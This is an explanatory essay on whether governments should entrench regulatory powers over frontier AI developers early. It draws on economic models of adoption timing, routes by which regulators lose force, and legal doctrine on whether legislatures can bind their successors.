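# Entrenching regulatory authority over AI before developers become economically indispensable

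## What early entrenchment means and how regulators lose power

Early entrenchment is a proposal for governments to give regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) durable legal powers now, before the economy comes to depend on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers). Supporters argue that a government can impose rules on an industry with little disruption while the industry is small. Once jobs, investment and public services depend on it, the same rules cause more disruption, and those they would harm have the means to resist.

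In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technologies. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to choose good rules. By the time the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, attributes the difficulty to the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes the same process as a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

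Supporters of early entrenchment argue that late control is difficult. Critics can argue just as fairly that early lawmakers know too little and may entrench a rule that proves useless or harmful. Late control also sometimes works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Advocates of control tended to lose at first, but then the growth of traffic and industry made the harm harder to deny, and engineers showed that the remedies worked at moderate cost. But these risks involved familiar flows of energy and pollutants, and the environment could tolerate the delay. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases, and general-purpose AI looks very much like one of them.

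### Regulators and their powers

A regulator is a public body whose job is to make an industry follow rules. Its authority comes from a statute, a law passed by the legislature that sets which firms the regulator covers, what it may order them to do, who appoints its head and how it is funded. Its standing power is the authority that the statute already gives it and that it can use without asking the legislature again.

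Regulators' main powers can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the power to demand information, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to make listed companies file audited accounts. Inspection is stronger because officials don't have to rely on what a firm chooses to report. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year. The power to set standards ranks above inspection. American car makers must meet federal safety standards, but they certify their own vehicles, and the regulator generally steps in only after a car is on sale.

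Licensing, or pre-market approval, reverses that order, since nobody may carry on the activity or sell the product until the regulator permits it. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* gives the examples of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the airwaves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The strongest power is to halt something already under way. The Federal Aviation Administration used it in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

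The step from standards to licensing is the largest because it changes who suffers from delay. When a regulator is slow or understaffed, a firm subject only to standards can carry on, while a firm that needs a licence has to wait. Still, strong formal powers do not guarantee much in practice. A regulator that could halt a product but had no right to inspect it would seldom know when to act, and licensing does not restrain firms if officials approve every applicant.

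### The survival of an agency and the survival of its strictness

To entrench a law or an institution is to make it harder than usual for later decisions to undo. Legal scholars disagree about how broadly to use the word. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) limits it to statutes or internal legislative rules that bind later legislative action in the same form. The clearest example would be an act that declared itself unrepealable. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls such legal barriers formal entrenchment, and also includes functional entrenchment, in which the obstacle to change is political.

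Levinson and Sachs give the example of Social Security, the US public pension system, which no legal barrier protects from repeal. On the usual account, it lasts because it created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it. But Levinson and Sachs add that a policy is not entrenched if it lasts because voters still want it. Laws against homicide have endured for that reason, and Social Security may have too. An agency's long life is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment until we know whether a majority ever wanted to abolish it.

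The wider sense fits the debate about AI. Congress could repeal almost any AI statute with a new one, so hardly any of the current proposals would count under the narrow definition. But an AI law could still use the functional methods. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that has passed strict climate rules and expects to lose the next election. It could set up tradeable emission permits, giving the firms that hold them a reason to defend the scheme, or it could hand broad authority to a sympathetic agency that later politicians would find harder to move. An AI law might similarly require outside audits, which would create auditors whose income depended on the requirement.

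A law that entrenches regulation could aim to preserve the agency, including its name, statute, staff and place in government, or the agency's strictness, meaning how much it makes firms do that they would not have done anyway. Anyone worried about frontier developers surely wants to preserve strictness, and values the agency as a means to it. Either can survive without the other. Erosion occurs when a regulator loses practical force while its statute stays on the books, and a study that counts only abolished agencies will miss it. An agency's powers can also outlast the agency. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984, but the board's consumer-protection powers passed to the Department of Transportation and remained in use.

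### Six routes by which a regulator loses force

1. Repeal or amendment. The legislature abolishes the regulator or rewrites its statute. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887, at the end of 1995. This is the most visible route and usually the hardest, since it takes a new law on a subject that the regulator's defenders are watching.

2. Budget. The powers stay as they were, but the money to use them shrinks. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had nearly 1,000 employees in 1980 and little more than 400 in 2007. Where the legislature votes the money every year, opponents need not win a repeal. They need only hold out for a smaller sum in a bill that has to pass anyway.

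3. Personnel. A government can appoint leaders who dislike the regulator's mission, dismiss those who pursue it, or leave posts empty. The Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign finance, needs four votes to act on an enforcement case. For most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020 it did not have four members.

4. Non-enforcement or reinterpretation. Officials decline to apply the law, or read it so that it demands less. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and renewed that instruction several times during the year.

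5. Court rulings. A judge can cut down a power that the legislature never touched. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for power plants by assuming a shift from coal to cleaner sources. The words of the Act were the same the day after.

6. Exemption or preemption. The legislature takes some firms or products out of the regulator's reach, or uses national law to override state and local law (preemption). The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 did both. It freed most privately traded derivatives from federal commodities regulation, and it overrode state gambling laws that might otherwise have applied to them. For AI, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed in March that Congress preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI and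 stop states from regulating AI development.

Repeal and exemption require the legislature to reopen the law. The other routes do not, so they are easier for an industry to use and harder for the public to see. They can also be used together. A regulator with a smaller staff brings fewer cases, and a new head can then describe the drop as a change of priorities.

The same list can be used in every later case, from nuclear power to state AI laws, to identify which routes opponents used and which the regulator's design had closed. A regulator's loss of power does not by itself prove that industry pressure caused it or that the public was harmed. Many economists welcomed the end of the Interstate Commerce Commission because they thought it had sheltered railways and trucking companies from competition. Supporting early entrenchment therefore requires cases in which an industry grew and then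 weakened a regulator that was worth keeping.

### The designs on offer

Five designs recur in proposals for a durable regulator, and each makes more sense when set against the route it is supposed to block.

A legislature can grant standing powers with a trigger, a condition in the law that brings a duty or power into effect. The trigger might be a dangerous capability or a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers can then vote while the industry is small, and the power takes effect when the industry is large, without a second vote that lobbyists could block. A trigger does not protect the regulator's budget, and officials or courts may still interpret it narrowly. Technical progress can also make a numerical threshold irrelevant.

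Independent funding, such as fees on the companies, protects a regulator from losing power through its budget, because the money doesn't depend on an annual vote. Removal protection, which allows an agency's head to be dismissed only for stated causes, only partly protects the regulator from losing power through personnel changes. It can't fill an empty post or guarantee that the next appointee will be competent. Both protections are set by statute, so legislators can amend them and opponents can challenge them in court.

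Licensing works differently because firms need the agency's approval to proceed. If the agency has no staff, it issues no licences, so firms have their own reason to want it properly funded. That should make cutting its budget a less attractive way to weaken it. But the pressure may shift to the standard that applicants must meet, or to exemptions from needing a licence. Licences also favour those who already hold them. Brookings compares a federal licence to a moat around a castle and finds it unsurprising that the dominant AI companies like the idea.

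Finally, treaty commitments are meant to deter repeal. A government that has promised other states to keep a rule can't drop it without breaking or leaving the agreement, so it faces diplomatic as well as domestic consequences. Quiet non-enforcement is harder for the other parties to detect unless they can carry out inspections.

On their face, then, none of the five covers all six routes, and a serious proposal would have to combine several of them.

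### How much depends on AI firms in late 2026

The case for acting early assumes that AI companies are not yet too important to overrule, but they are already very large in financial terms. Phillips (2026), in *AI vs. the rest of the economy*, put the share of AI-linked companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at close to 50% in October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), reported a Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds, in which technology made up about 44% of stock investments. Many voters who don't work for these firms therefore have a stake in them, perhaps without knowing it. 凤凰网 also linked the fall in American shares in the week of the November midterm elections to the prospect that newly elected Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Share prices thus already respond to the mere possibility of restriction, and legislators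 can see this.

The rest of the economy depends on AI much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that spending on data centres and their equipment ran at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman got the 0.3% figure by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In the same model, an end to the boom and the accompanying stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year, well short of a recession. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June, found that adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. On this evidence, AI firms are indispensable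 to many investment portfolios but not yet to the daily running of most businesses. If the early-entrenchment argument is right, the easiest time to entrench regulatory authority has partly passed, and growing adoption is shortening what remains.

The United States has no general federal AI regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models, and existing agencies apply their own laws to AI within their fields. In March, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress that would each create one inside the Commerce Department. It also reports that the White House's "SI Force", a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because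 a president created the task force, the next president can dissolve it.

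## Models of a race between regulators and a growing industry

Growing adoption strengthens the case for acting early only if it causes governments to lose the power to act later. Callander explains how that could happen. Officials learn what harm a new technology does mainly by watching people use it, but that use also makes the industry grow, which brings it revenue and political power. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

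Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, argues that organised groups matter more in politics than opinion polls do, because politicians can safely ignore voters who won't base their vote on the issue. On this view, an industry's power has four sources: numbers (the votes inside the firms and their supply chains), message (how far the public sympathises with them), money, and coverage (whether the votes are in places where the electoral system makes them count). Market size alone doesn't determine how much of each an industry has, since a very rich company can employ few people, all of them in one safe district. Money alone can still bring considerable influence. Callander's example is the crypto industry, which used the huge valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

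The first firms to grow also have the first chance to lobby for technical standards that suit their products. Later entrants then have a reason to copy the established approach, even if a different one would have been better or safer. Callander gives no equations or data for any of this, and therefore doesn't estimate how fast the power to regulate declines.

### Whether officials can learn without letting the industry grow

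The first step in the argument is open to dispute. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's dangers simply as time passes, however few people use it. In their model an economy can move, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may bring a disaster. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ the rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector which has switched cannot switch back. Each quiet year lowers μ. A government that cares only about total welfare should let a sector switch once

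gain today > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster).

Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors that switch can't go back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster growth calls for more delay because they assume that damage rises with capability. When damage is small compared with output, faster growth calls for less delay. Private firms adopt too quickly in either growth case because they bear only part of the damage. The remedies are taxes on use or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, and in the model the government can impose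 these at any time.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In Gans's two-period model, each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, a larger damage d. The share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period is also the probability that any harm comes to light, so with no use there is no learning. If adoption is reversible, full adoption at once is worthwhile when

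b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where μ is now the probability that AI is harmful and δ the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, d = 4, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, values chosen here for illustration. The first period then loses 0.2 on average, but the second gains 0.63, because the government keeps AI if it proves safe and drops it if it doesn't. Even a government that expects AI to do net harm should let it spread in order to find out.

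If adoption is irreversible, Gans advises an optimistic government to hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want to try a little AI to gain information. This advice depends heavily on reversibility, which Gans treats as a fixed property of the technology. Callander accepts learning by doing but argues that reversibility is partly political and declines as the industry grows. Gans explicitly excludes the concentration of political power from the model.

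### The value of waiting

Investment theory gives opponents of early AI laws a serious argument. When a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming, the option to decide later is valuable. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a pollution policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it today, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Yet waiting ten years to learn whether the pollution does severe or only mild damage is worth $87 million more, because there is a 50% chance the government will find that it need not spend the money. The case for acting early is stronger when the pollution lasts longer. If the pollutant fades at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting at once beats waiting by $162 million.

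In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI bills. Rinehart writes that regulators can act now or "hold their authority in reserve", and that existing consumer-protection and product-recall powers cover many harms in the meantime. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise recommends "strategic forbearance" to the White House's science office.

Callander would object that the authority may not remain available. Pindyck doesn't calculate how much this risk matters, but it can be estimated from the paper's figures. In the original example, the right to adopt the policy in year ten is worth about $587 million today, so a 15% chance that the industry will have blocked it by then would wipe out the $87 million advantage of waiting. That advantage is small, and in other cases waiting could still be better at a much higher risk. Pindyck's theory also counts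 against entrenchment, because entrenchment makes an early mistake more damaging.

### A worked example of the race

This example doesn't come from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented. An industry's political power starts at 1 and doubles every year. A rule can pass only while that power is below 20. The chance that officials would choose the right rule starts at 10% and rises by 15 percentage points a year. A right rule is worth +1, a wrong rule −1, and no rule 0. Any rule that passes is permanent, and harm done before it passes doesn't count.

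| Year | Industry power | Chance of choosing the right rule | Can a rule pass? | Expected value of legislating that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Yes | −0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | Yes | −0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 55% | Yes | +0.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 70% | Yes | +0.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 85% | No | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | No | 0 |

In this model, a government that waits for certainty never passes a rule. A government that legislates in the first three years does worse than one that never legislates, because it will probably make a bad rule permanent. The best time to legislate is year 4, the last year in which it is possible, and even then the rule has a 30% chance of being wrong. Real officials would not know which year was their last chance to legislate.

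Doubling the limit to 40 gives officials only one more year, whereas doubling the speed of learning lets them reach certainty in year 3. But if officials learn only from use, they can't learn faster without also letting the industry grow faster. Slowing the industry wouldn't help either, because they would reach the limit later but know no more when they did. A slowdown improves the odds only if officials can learn something from testing and research without wide deployment.

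### Delegating early

Callander's first remedy is to give authority over AI to an independent agency before anyone knows what the rules should be. In the example, the legislature votes in year 1, while the industry is weak, and the agency writes its rule in year 6, when it knows enough to do so. The industry needs a new statute to overrule the agency, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate. The legislative obstacles that would have blocked a late rule therefore protect the agency. Callander also wants Congress to name the responsible agency in advance, so that firms can't choose the friendliest of several.

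Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, model when a legislature gains by delegating to an agency. The outcome of a policy equals the policy plus a shock, which moves it up or down by γ. If the legislature fixes a rule at the median legislator's preferred point, m, and gridlock prevents repair, the outcome misses m by γ, for a loss of γ². An agency can see the shock and correct for it, but it steers towards its own preferred point, a, for a loss of (a − m)². The median legislator is therefore better off delegating when the distance between a and m is smaller than the likely shock. Uncertainty about AI makes γ large, which favours delegation. However, the model omits industry lobbying of the agency, which could move a.

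An early rule has no such means of correction. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but to build expertise, gather information and design flexible powers, all of which take years. They warn that an unprepared government may later regulate too harshly. Their proposal keeps much of the value of waiting if the flexible powers include authority to issue binding rules. Without that authority, a government with more staff and information would learn faster but would still need a late vote.

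Whether delegation is the better choice depends on how likely the agency is to last. Suppose the agency in the example keeps its force until year 6 with probability s, and otherwise there is no rule. Delegating is then worth s, so it beats the best fixed rule only if s is above 0.4. If a weakened agency would instead adopt a wrong rule that suits the industry, the value falls to 2s − 1 and s must exceed 0.7. The danger of regulatory capture, which Callander acknowledges, therefore raises how durable an agency must be for early delegation to be the better choice.

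### Dividing the industry

Callander's second remedy is to shape the market so that economic power converts less easily into political power. The government might keep the firms with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. Whether it regulates AI models or the applications built on them would also affect how the industry divides. Callander hopes rival firms would then lobby against one another and by doing so reveal what they know.

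*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) gives reason to doubt that last hope. In its model, firms know how good their products would be under a new technology, and the regulator doesn't. Firms can tell the regulator anything without penalty, and it can't check what they say. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so any newcomer that expects to win the market will urge approval, even of something harmful. The regulator can believe the established firm when it recommends approval, because that firm has a business to lose. But the established firm won't recommend a good innovation that would let a rival replace it. Callander and Li cite FM radio in the 1930s as an example. RCA, the established firm, warned the Federal Communications Commission of interference, and the resulting restrictions held FM back for more than a decade.

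When the established firm has more rivals, one of them is more likely to displace it, so its advice to the regulator becomes less useful. If the regulator forbids the technology by default, extra competition lowers the chance of approval and leaves society worse off. If the regulator allows it by default, which is closer to the position of AI today, competition makes the regulator less likely to learn of a harm in time. Very strong competition can still help by raising the quality of the winning product. The model excludes hard evidence and sets aside an equilibrium in which all the firms tell the truth, and its results depend on both choices. Inspection and testing would supply hard evidence, so a government that splits up the industry has more reason to give its regulator the power to inspect and test.

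### Backlash, disasters and missing estimates

An industry can gain money while it loses public sympathy, and something like this has happened to AI because of data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over them helped Democrats win Congress. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the elections, much of it through super PACs, which are committees that can spend without limit. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

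These totals combine two industries, and the AI groups had mostly avoided such contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two main AI networks had spent far more in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the author of a New York AI bill, who lost in June. That sum includes money from both sides, so it can't show that the industry bought the result. The elections are good evidence that spending has difficulty overcoming open public anger, but weaker evidence about the technical details of a statute, where few votes are at stake and, on Olson's view, organised groups do best.

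A disaster can also make regulation possible again after an industry has grown too large to regulate. Callander regrets that Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only after the financial industry's malpractice in the 2000s, but the same example shows a legislature acting against an industry that was already large. In the worked example, a scandal that raised the limit to 100 in year 6 would let officials pass a rule they knew to be right. Waiting would then be better than legislating in year 4 if the chance of such a scandal were above 40%, ignoring the damage from the scandal. Counting on a scandal is risky, because some harms build up too slowly to cause one and others may be impossible to reverse by the time they do.

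No one has fitted any of these models to data on AI regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their results depend on, and they set the initial risk of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Nobody has measured how quickly an industry's political power grows, or how much it needs to block a law. That power can't double every year for ever. If it levels off before the industry can block laws, a government that waits loses only the protection it could have had in the meantime, and the case for entrenching authority early becomes much weaker.

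## Whether one legislature can bind the next

In the worked example of the race, any rule that passed was permanent. Real statutes are easier to undo, because a legislature can normally repeal whatever an earlier one enacted. Most British and American lawyers hold that a legislature can't take this power away from its successors.

### The rule and the reasons for it

William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s shaped the law of Britain and its colonies, wrote that acts of Parliament limiting the power of later Parliaments "bind not". He reasoned that a sovereign Parliament has no superior, and that an earlier Parliament would be superior to a later one if the later one could not repeal its acts. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that "[t]here is no law that Parliament cannot change".

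Parliament tried to bind its successors in 1800, when it united the churches of England and Ireland "for ever", but it separated them again in 1869. Dicey took such cases as proof that entrenchment fails. Posner and Vermeule, in *Legislative Entrenchment*, reply that these terms lasted longer than many constitutions.

American lawyers have added other reasons. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (Point of Order, 2013) explains John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport's argument that an unrepealable law would work as a constitutional amendment that nobody had ratified. Julian Eule argued that voters choose each Congress for a limited term, so members who could bind later Congresses would go on governing after the voters had replaced them.

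### What American courts have enforced

*Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) is the usual starting point, although the Supreme Court ruled against the later legislature. In 1795 Georgia's legislators sold about 35 million acres to speculators in a deal riddled with bribery. Voters threw many of them out, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal another's general laws. But buyers already held the land, and the US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so the sale stood.

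A promise about how government will be organised has less protection. In 1846 Ohio made Canfield the permanent seat of its county, on condition that the townspeople supplied land and money for the buildings. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the Supreme Court let the state move the seat to Youngstown. Congress had "perpetually dedicated" Rock Creek Park in Washington as a park, but a later Congress approved a fire station there. Neighbouring landowners, who had paid a charge for the benefit of the park, sued. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) the Court held that they had no right to keep the park as it was, and that one Congress's wishes do not bind the next.

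*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is the closest of these cases to AI regulation. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset, "supervisory goodwill", towards their minimum capital. Congress ended the practice in 1989, which left three banks short of the minimum, and regulators seized two of them. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the new capital rules stayed in force. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million.

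A contract can therefore make a change of policy expensive without preventing it, and it protects only the parties to it. A frontier developer with a clear written promise of lenient treatment might win damages if Congress later tightened the rules, but citizens who had relied on strict rules would get nothing if Congress loosened them. So contracts entrench leniency better than they entrench regulation.

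### Posner and Vermeule's challenge

Posner and Vermeule want to abolish the rule against entrenchment. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A legislature can write a statute that protects itself from repeal.
2. Nothing in the US Constitution forbids such a statute.
3. Ordinary laws also constrain later majorities, and nobody calls them illegitimate for that.
4. Entrenchment has real uses and is no more open to abuse than other powers.
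5. Legislatures should therefore be free to bind their successors, within the Constitution's other limits.

A legislature could ban bicycles from a park and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later simple majority could then repeal the voting requirement first and the ban second. The legislature can prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the voting requirement. This answers the claim that a law cannot logically protect itself from repeal.

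A later Congress could leave an entrenched ban on cycling in parks in place and order the park police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges regularly spot disguised conflicts between laws. But a president can give the same order without a new law, which leaves judges nothing to compare with the ban. Even a perfectly entrenched AI statute could be undermined by weak enforcement, bad appointments and a shrinking budget.

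Posner and Vermeule argue that the Constitution's amendment procedure applies only to its own text, not to statutes. They also point out that Congress may write a law that expires on a set date, which likewise forces a later Congress to act if it wants a different result. These are good replies to the textual arguments, but they leave open who would enforce an entrenched law. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should, and Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that this omission makes their case incoherent.

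Doran (2018) argues in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* that because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules, a later Congress can treat its repeal as valid, and the earlier law binds it only if it chooses to be bound. This doesn't quite refute Posner and Vermeule, since a court could accept that Congress had properly passed the repeal and still apply the older law. But American courts don't do that, and Posner and Vermeule don't ask them to.

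Posner and Vermeule's best argument concerns democracy. Suppose that Congress keeps cyclists out by replacing concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cycling must pay to repave them, and nobody thinks this unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule ask why a political burden should be worse than a financial one. Doran counts Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, among the critics who treat such burdens as different in kind from a legal bar. The critics are right about a law that nobody may ever repeal, because no later majority could overcome that bar. A two-thirds requirement is harder to distinguish from the expense of repaving.

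The claim about abuse is the weakest. Posner and Vermeule write that lobbyists would pay more for an entrenched law but then spend less on defending it. This addresses how much interest groups would spend, whereas Sterk worries that they would use entrenchment to benefit themselves and harm later generations. An AI industry already able to shape the first law would gain from a power to entrench it.

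Congress has also used a milder device. It wrote into the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, that later statutes change the Act only if they do so expressly. An AI law could include the same clause to make it harder to amend the law without saying so. The protection is slight, however, because the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about a similar clause, that a later Congress may still change the earlier law by implication.

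Congress can also attach automatic consequences to a later Congress's decisions. In 2011 it capped future spending and provided for automatic cuts if later Congresses exceeded the caps. As Doran recounts, the next three Congresses each voted to relax the caps.

### Binding the procedure instead of the policy

Commonwealth courts have sometimes allowed a legislature to bind its successors on how they make a law, though not on what the law contains. Lawyers call this the "manner and form" theory.

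In 1929 the conservative government of New South Wales passed a law that required a referendum to abolish the state's upper house or to repeal the requirement itself. A Labor government then got bills through both houses to repeal the requirement and abolish the upper house, but held no referendum. Arthur Trethowan, a member of the upper house, sued. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, ruled that the bills could not lawfully receive royal assent. The state held a referendum on abolition in 1961, and voters rejected it.

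The ruling rested on a British statute of 1865, which required colonial legislatures changing their own constitution, powers or procedure to follow any manner and form set by existing law. Australian states are still bound by a similar provision. That provision would not protect an ordinary regulatory statute, and the parliament in London was not bound by any such rule.

*Jackson v Attorney General* (2005) reopened the question for Britain. Parliament had banned fox hunting without the consent of the House of Lords, using a procedure it had created in 1911 and loosened in 1949. Hunters argued the 1949 change was invalid because the Lords had never agreed to it either. All nine judges rejected the challenge. Two of them, Lord Steyn and Baroness Hale, suggested that a Parliament able to make some laws easier to pass might also make others harder, for example by requiring a referendum. The court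 did not rely on that suggestion to decide the case, so it did not become law.

A voting requirement achieves little when it doesn't cover its own repeal, as events in Britain showed in 2019. Under a 2011 act, an early general election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons. Boris Johnson's government failed to get them on October 28. The next day the Commons approved an early election by passing a short, ordinary bill that needed only a simple majority.

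### Constitutions and popular votes

A constitutional clause is the most secure form of entrenchment, but it is out of reach for a federal AI regulator because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Many other constitutions are easier to change. Versteeg and Zackin use data from national and American state constitutions to challenge the common view that constitutions exist mainly to protect broad principles from change.

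Some American states offer a more practical method, entrenching laws by popular vote. Californians created a privacy regulator this way in 2020, through Proposition 24, and the agency has since written rules on automated decision-making. State legislators can amend the law by a simple majority if the change furthers its purpose, but they need voters' approval to weaken it. State courts can enforce this formal entrenchment, but it offers no protection if Congress preempts the state law.

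### The filibuster and other veto points

In the US Senate, 60 of the 100 members must normally agree to end debate on a bill, so 41 opponents can block it, a tactic known as the filibuster. Posner and Vermeule called the rule a classic entrenchment because a motion to change it can itself be filibustered. That description fits less well since 2013 and 2017, when simple majorities ended the filibuster for nominations by voting to reinterpret the rule. In testimony to the Senate, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that a filibuster rule would be unconstitutional if a new majority could not change it.

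In 2026, President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the legislative filibuster and pass a voting bill, but the majority leader, John Thune, resisted and the filibuster survived (Elliott, 2026, *John Thune Isn’t Bowing to Trump’s Pressure*). Democrats will take over the Senate in January with 56 seats, and Greene (2026) finds them divided on reform in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* Even if they end the filibuster, Trump could veto their bills, so *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) suggests that the change may not matter until 2029.

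The Senate filibuster would make an AI law harder both to pass and to repeal. A bill to create a regulator would need at least four Republican votes in the new Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Once it passed, repeal would face the same obstacles. If Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass the law, a later president and narrow majorities in both houses could repeal it.

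The filibuster also does not protect a regulator's staff or budget. A simple majority can confirm a hostile agency head and pass certain budget measures, and any 41 senators can block a funding bill the regulator needs.

Congress can cancel an agency's new rules more easily than it can repeal the agency's statute. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can cancel a recent rule by simple majority, with no filibuster, if the president signs. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission required internet providers to get customers' consent before selling their browsing histories. Congress cancelled the rule in 2017, by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate, and the 1996 act bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. This weakens Callander's case for early delegation, which assumed that the industry would need a statute with 60 Senate votes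 to overrule an agency. However early Congress delegates authority, a later Congress and president can cancel a rule by simple majority soon after the agency issues it.

### Procedures that outlast a coalition

Political scientists have studied how a coalition that expects to lose power can build an agency that keeps to its original purpose. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which Levinson and Sachs cite, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that legislators do this largely through procedure. Legislators can't foresee every decision the agency will face, but they can settle in advance who must supply evidence, who bears the burden of proof and who may sue. These rules "stack the deck" for the groups the legislators want to help.

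The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to publish a study of environmental effects before approving a major project. The studies gave environmental groups information they would otherwise have lacked, and the groups could sue over a poor study whoever was president. An AI statute could similarly require the regulator to publish its safety evaluation before a model is released.

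The right to sue matters because American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, a presumption the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Congress can overcome it by giving the agency a definite duty with a deadline and letting outsiders sue when the agency misses it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups used a right to sue under the Clean Air Act to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Court ordered the agency to reconsider on grounds found in the act. Two years later, under a new president, the agency found that the gases endanger public health. The lawsuit had forced the agency to decide but could not make its decision permanent, and during Trump's second term the agency moved to withdraw the finding.

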